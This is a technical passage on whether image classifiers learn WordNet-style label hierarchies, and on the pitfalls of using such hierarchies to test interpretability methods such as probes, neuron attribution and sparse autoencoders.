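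A better option is to build a superclass around something removable. In the dataset of Hesse and colleagues, one could group all the species that share one of the four beaks and call them "hookbills". The labels would make "hookbill" necessary for every species in the group, and removing the beak would test whether the network needs it. It usually shouldn't, because the other four parts are usually enough to identify the species. Hesse and colleagues drew their 50 species at random from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so there is about a 94% chance that no other species shares a given bird's other four parts. A network that had learned the species well would still name most of these birds without their beaks. Both the perfect necessity score from the labels and the low one from the intervention would be correct.

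## Do classifiers organise what they learn along the label hierarchy?

Classifiers do organise what they learn along the label hierarchy to some extent, although much of the agreement probably arises because related classes look alike. This matters for any test that uses the hierarchy to check what a method finds inside a network, such as the test of the "dog" direction. If a network trained on 1,000 narrow classes has no representation of "feline", a method that finds none is right, but the test will score it as wrong.

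A network can classify cats well without representing felines in general. For example, its last layer could have 1,000 activations that each respond to one class. A linear probe could then detect felines perfectly by adding up the 13 cat activations. Another probe could detect a random group of 13 classes just as well, even one that included Persian cats and sundials. A successful probe for "feline" is therefore evidence of a hierarchy only if probes for random groups of the same size do worse.

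### Neurons that respond to animals

Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, looked for broad WordNet concepts in networks that had learned only narrow labels such as "husky". A neuron in their study is one channel of a layer, which produces a small grid of activations for each image. They score every neuron for every concept in three steps:

1. Take an image of the concept and calculate how strongly each position in the grid affects the logit of the image's class. For "animal", the image might show a husky, and the logit would be the one for "husky". Positions with a strong effect form the concept's region, and the rest count as background.
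2. Train a linear classifier to separate the concept's regions from the background and from the regions of other concepts.
3. Calculate each neuron's Shapley value, which here is the average change in the classifier's output when the neuron joins a random set of other neurons.

In a late layer of VGG-19, neuron 445 had the highest score for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and it also contributed to "canine". Other neurons mattered mainly for narrow concepts or for the broadest one, "whole", which covers animals, people and plants. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks learn hierarchical concepts automatically.

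Overlap between the concepts explains part of this result. All five of neuron 445's concepts include all 118 dog breeds, so a neuron that responded only to dogs would help to recognise all five concepts. The classifier for "mammal" also improved with depth, from an F1 score of 0.04 in an early layer to about 0.8 in the late one. But the narrow classes also become easier to tell apart in later layers, and that alone could make "mammal" easier to detect, as in the imaginary layer.

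The scores also have no sign, because Wang and colleagues take the absolute value of each change. Neuron 199 scored high for both "bird" and "car", and they infer that it detects both. According to their activation maps, however, it responds to birds' heads and becomes inactive on car wheels. Its inactivity there may help the classifier recognise a car.

To check the scores, they trained "animal" classifiers on only some of a layer's neurons and used them to draw boxes around birds in CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was above 50%. The table compares the neurons that had the highest Shapley values to neurons picked at random.

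| Network | Top 10% of neurons | Random 10% | Top 80% | Random 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 66.6% | 56.2% | 64.8% | 61.5% |
| ResNet50 | 60.2% | 4.7% | 80.2% | 76.5% |
| Inception v3 | 49.0% | 14.2% | 56.2% | 53.0% |

In ResNet50 and Inception v3, the top-scoring tenth of neurons did far better than a random tenth, so the scores pick out informative neurons. In VGG16, a random tenth (about 51 neurons) did almost as well as the top tenth. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' view that only a few of VGG16's neurons are responsible for "animal".

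A classifier could also do well on this check without being able to tell animals from other objects. Every picture in the dataset shows a bird, so it would only have to find whatever object is in the foreground. Even when neurons do locate the bird, that doesn't show that the network needs them to name it.

### Groups that form without the tree

If a network arranges what it learns along the hierarchy, pictures from related classes should have similar embeddings. In 2023, Shen and colleagues tested this on their 12 datasets. Each dataset has 10 or 17 superclasses, with two ImageNet classes in each superclass and 50 images per class. They repeatedly merged the most similar groups of embeddings until there were as many clusters as superclasses. They then measured purity and adjusted mutual information. Purity is the average share of a cluster that belongs to its most common superclass. Adjusted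 mutual information measures the overlap between clusters and labels, corrected for chance.

Shen and colleagues mainly asked whether embeddings designed to be hierarchical capture the label hierarchy better than ordinary ones. One such design, MERU, is a version of CLIP that uses hyperbolic space, where the available room grows quickly with distance from the centre, as the number of branches does in a tree. MERU and ordinary CLIP recovered the superclasses about equally well. The other design, Matryoshka representations, trains a network so that the first few numbers of an embedding also work as a shorter embedding. A Matryoshka ResNet50 separated the narrow classes better than an ordinary ResNet50, but it recovered superclasses better only on the four datasets with the most similar classes. Shen and colleagues conclude that the special designs don't capture hierarchy better in general,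 and that ordinary embeddings are competitive without any training on the label hierarchy.

A cluster only shows that pictures are similar, though. A network could place African and Indian elephants together without having a feature for elephants. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such features directly. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild activations x from a long list z of mostly inactive features by minimising

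‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets the penalty for active features. Olson and colleagues trained one autoencoder with 12,288 features for each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, an image model that learned from pictures without class labels. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet class that contains them all. The feature's ontological coverage is

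(classes that activate the feature) / (ImageNet classes inside that WordNet class)

A feature that is active for all 13 cats and nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it also responds to one breed of dog, the smallest class that contains all 14 is "carnivore", which includes at least the 13 cats and 118 dogs. The coverage then drops to at most 14/131, or about 0.11. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that this can penalise a feature too heavily for a single stray class.

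At layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones. An exception responded to seven birds, with a coverage of 0.119, which implies 59 bird classes in total. By layer 36, 90 features that responded to several classes had a coverage of 1, among them features for whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays. (The paper's discussion credits early layers with the stronger alignment, but its results point to the later ones.)

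Ninety is less than 1% of the features, and some of the groups are tiny. ImageNet has only two whale classes, the killer whale and the grey whale. Still, two classes drawn at random would rarely make up a complete WordNet class, so chance is a poor explanation. The groups can't come from class labels either, because DINOv2 never saw them in training. Appearance is a better explanation, since a model that groups images by how they look will reproduce the parts of the tree where related classes look alike.

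### When a narrow feature replaces a broad one

An autoencoder can also miss a broad concept that the network represents. Suppose the activations for a Persian cat are f + g, where f is a direction that all cats share and g is what sets Persian cats apart. f and g have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. With one feature for f and one for g, each active at strength 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single feature along f + g reconstructs the same activations at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ.

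Training therefore favours a "Persian cat" feature that already includes what cats have in common. The "feline" feature then does not activate on Persian cats but still activates on the other 12 kinds, which researchers call absorption. Using the feature's activity as the concept value would give a class-conditioned score of −1 for "feline" and the prediction "Persian cat", although f is present in every Persian cat picture. The test would record a failure even though the calculation was sound and the network contained the concept.

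Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, propose ways to measure this without WordNet. They start from a hierarchy built out of the features themselves, in which a parent feature such as "tennis" has children such as "tennis racket". Their activation implication score is

P(parent active | child active)

which is the class-conditioned measure on a scale from 0 to 1, with features in place of predictions and labels. It has the same weakness, since a parent that is active on every image scores 1, as "entity" would. A second score, the share of images with an active parent in which at least one child is also active, helps to expose such parents.

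Absorption also has a gradual form, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Grandien and colleagues detect it by correlating the parent's strength with that of its strongest child. In current autoencoders trained on visual data, they found a basis for sensible hierarchies, but both forms of absorption systematically reduced the quality of those hierarchies. A missing "feline" feature is therefore weak evidence that the network has no feline representation.

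### Models built around a hierarchy

Researchers can build the label hierarchy into a network rather than ask whether the network discovers it. Three models from 2026 have the hierarchy built in, and they differ in what is checked against it.

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, explain each picture by a path through the tree. They average CLIP's embeddings of a class's pictures to get an embedding for the class, and average the children's embeddings to get one for each broader class. A cat's embedding then splits into steps:

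cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

To explain a new picture, the method starts at the top of the label hierarchy and considers only the children of the class it has reached. It keeps several promising paths, up to 32 on ImageNet, so it can still reach the right result after an early mistake.

Nguyen and colleagues score the steps against the tree using precision, the share of the selected steps that lie on a correct path, and recall, the share of that path that the method found. When WordNet has several paths to a class, they use the closest one. On ImageNet, ImageNette (a small subset of ImageNet) and CIFAR-100 (a dataset of 100 kinds of object), their method had higher precision and recall than the other interpretable methods they tried.

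Part of that advantage comes from the method only being able to return paths that the tree allows. If it ends a 14-step path at "Siamese cat" instead of "Persian cat", it still gets 13 steps right, for a precision of 93%. A method that can combine "animal" with "vehicle" has many more ways to be wrong. But the restriction can't explain all of the advantage, because the new method also beat a simpler one that follows paths down the same tree.

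Nguyen and colleagues also report that CLIP's embeddings fit the hierarchy geometrically. The difference between a child and its parent is nearly at right angles to the parent, which isn't the case for random pairs. Some of this follows from the averaging. If the parent's embedding a_p is the average of its b children's embeddings a_j, then

Σ_j (a_j − a_p) · a_p = (b a_p − b a_p) · a_p = 0

Because of the averaging, the dot products for each parent average exactly zero, even if its "children" are unrelated classes. Random groups of classes, averaged in the same way, would make a better control than random pairs. The other finding, that most branches form tight clusters apart from the rest, doesn't follow from the averaging, so it is better evidence that the embeddings reflect the tree.

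The model in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* learns broad concepts from labels and then searches for narrower ones within them. On ImageNet, the broad labels are 55 WordNet categories. The model represents each concept in an image as a vector. For each broad concept, a sparse autoencoder takes the vectors from images that show it and splits them into features. Each feature is a candidate for a narrower concept, and CLIP names it.

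The broad concepts have known answers, and the model ranked images with a concept above images without it 99% of the time. Its accuracy on ImageNet's classes was 78%, compared with 77% for an ordinary network of the same design. The narrower concepts have no reference labels on ImageNet, so 20 people judged them instead:

| Question | Discovered concepts | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Is the narrower concept an example of the broader one? | 67.9% | 4.0% |
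| Does the image show the narrower concept? | 54.8% | 0.9% |

The 67.9% includes 7.3% of answers that the two concepts were the same, so in those cases the split had found nothing narrower. Random words and random images are also easy to beat, and the name of another concept under the same parent would be a harder and more informative comparison. Even with these easy alternatives, people rejected 38.7% of the image labels, so many of the narrower concepts don't match their names well enough to serve as known answers.

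On five other datasets, the paper compares the discovered concepts with labels withheld from training. The average ranking score was between 0.85 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. But the average includes only concepts that had already matched a withheld label with a score above 0.7, so it was unlikely to be low.

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses just two levels of labels, such as "dog" and "Tibetan mastiff". Where a dataset has only one level, GPT-4 groups the labels. Each level has its own list of visible features and its own classifier. During training, a penalty discourages contradictory answers, such as "cat" at the upper level and "golden retriever" at the lower. Because this trains the predictions to follow the hierarchy, agreement between the two levels is not an independent result.

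These models don't show whether an ordinary classifier would learn the same hierarchy, but they could be useful as positive controls. A model with a separate output for "plant" certainly represents plants in some form, so if an explanation method doesn't find "plant" in it, the method is probably at fault.

### Relatives that look different

WordNet groups things by meaning, so some classes it puts together don't look much alike. Shen and colleagues took their superclasses from BREEDS, a version of the ImageNet hierarchy meant to reflect appearance as well as meaning. Even so, sundials and hourglasses form the superclass "timepiece" in one dataset, accordions and upright pianos form "keyboard instrument" in another, and studio couches share "sofa" with park benches.

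A network can recognise sundials and hourglasses without any feature that covers both. Suppose a method finds a "timepiece" direction from pictures of wall clocks and shows that a step along it doesn't raise the logit for "sundial". This result may be accurate, but a test based on the label hierarchy would count it as an error.

The label hierarchy also separates classes that look alike. One of Shen and colleagues' datasets puts timber wolves and red wolves under "wolf", dingoes and dholes under "wild dog", and cairn terriers and Newfoundlands under "dog". Yet a timber wolf looks more like a husky than a cairn terrier looks like a Newfoundland. If a network uses the same snout and ear features to recognise huskies and wolves, an accurate "dog" direction will raise the wolves' scores too, and an evaluation based on the hierarchy will penalise it. The raised wolf scores would be easy to miss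 in a chart of all 1,000 classes, because the wolves and wild dogs come directly after the dog breeds in ImageNet's list and would blend into the same peak.

A poor method can pass a hierarchy test when related classes happen to look alike or appear in similar settings. Olson and colleagues' whale feature gets full coverage whether it responds to whales or to any large dark shape in the sea. Their heat maps highlight the animals, which suggests that the feature isn't responding to the water alone, but it could still be responding to the shape. Probes can also pick up backgrounds, as the "dog" CAV may have done with lawns.

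To find out what distinguishes "polar bear" from "bear" in CLIP's embeddings, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the descriptions closest to the difference between the two. Nearly all of the top ten mention white, and one is "white cue ball". The direction for this step in the tree seems to represent mostly whiteness, which is less than the name "polar bear" implies, but an explanation that includes it gets the full score for any polar bear.

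Pictures from distant branches of the label hierarchy can expose such cases. Wang and colleagues' "bird" classifier seemed to work well on birds, but it also highlighted the wheels of cars. A test limited to animals would not have revealed this.

Xie and colleagues deal with the mismatch by leaving out the upper levels. They exclude "animal" because it depends on vague or invisible properties, such as being alive, and "canine" because taxonomic terms like it may be unfamiliar and too close to neighbouring levels. This keeps the explanations visual but removes most of the tree that a test could use.

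A hierarchy written by a language model may fit appearance better or worse than WordNet, so someone has to check. Nguyen and colleagues used one for CIFAR-100 and warn that a noisy hierarchy can produce wrong explanations. If the explanations are also graded against that hierarchy, a method that reproduces its mistakes will score well.

### How label errors reward the wrong network

Errors in the labels can also reverse the ranking of two networks. ImageNet mislabels some tigers as "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat. Suppose these tigers make up 12 of that class's 50 validation images, in line with Kisel and colleagues' estimate for the training images. Network A correctly predicts "tiger" for these 12 images, while network B has learned the error and predicts "tiger cat". Both networks predict the labelled class for every other image. The table gives their class-conditioned scores for the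 concept "domestic cat", first with concept values from the labels and then with values from what the images show.

| Network | Prediction | Score from labels | Score from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | tiger | −0.61 | −1 |
| A | tiger cat | +1 | +1 |
| B | tiger | −1 | −1 |
| B | tiger cat | +1 | +0.52 |

Judged against the labels, network B gets both scores exactly right, and network A appears to find "domestic cat" in some images labelled "tiger". But the pictures show that network A is right and network B is wrong. Better training makes this problem worse if it teaches a network to reproduce mistakes in the labels.

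For the concept "feline", all four scores are +1, so testers can guard against a known confusion between two classes by choosing a concept broad enough to contain both. The concept can't be too broad, however, because the members of a class such as "animal" look so different from one another that a good classifier may have no single feature for it.
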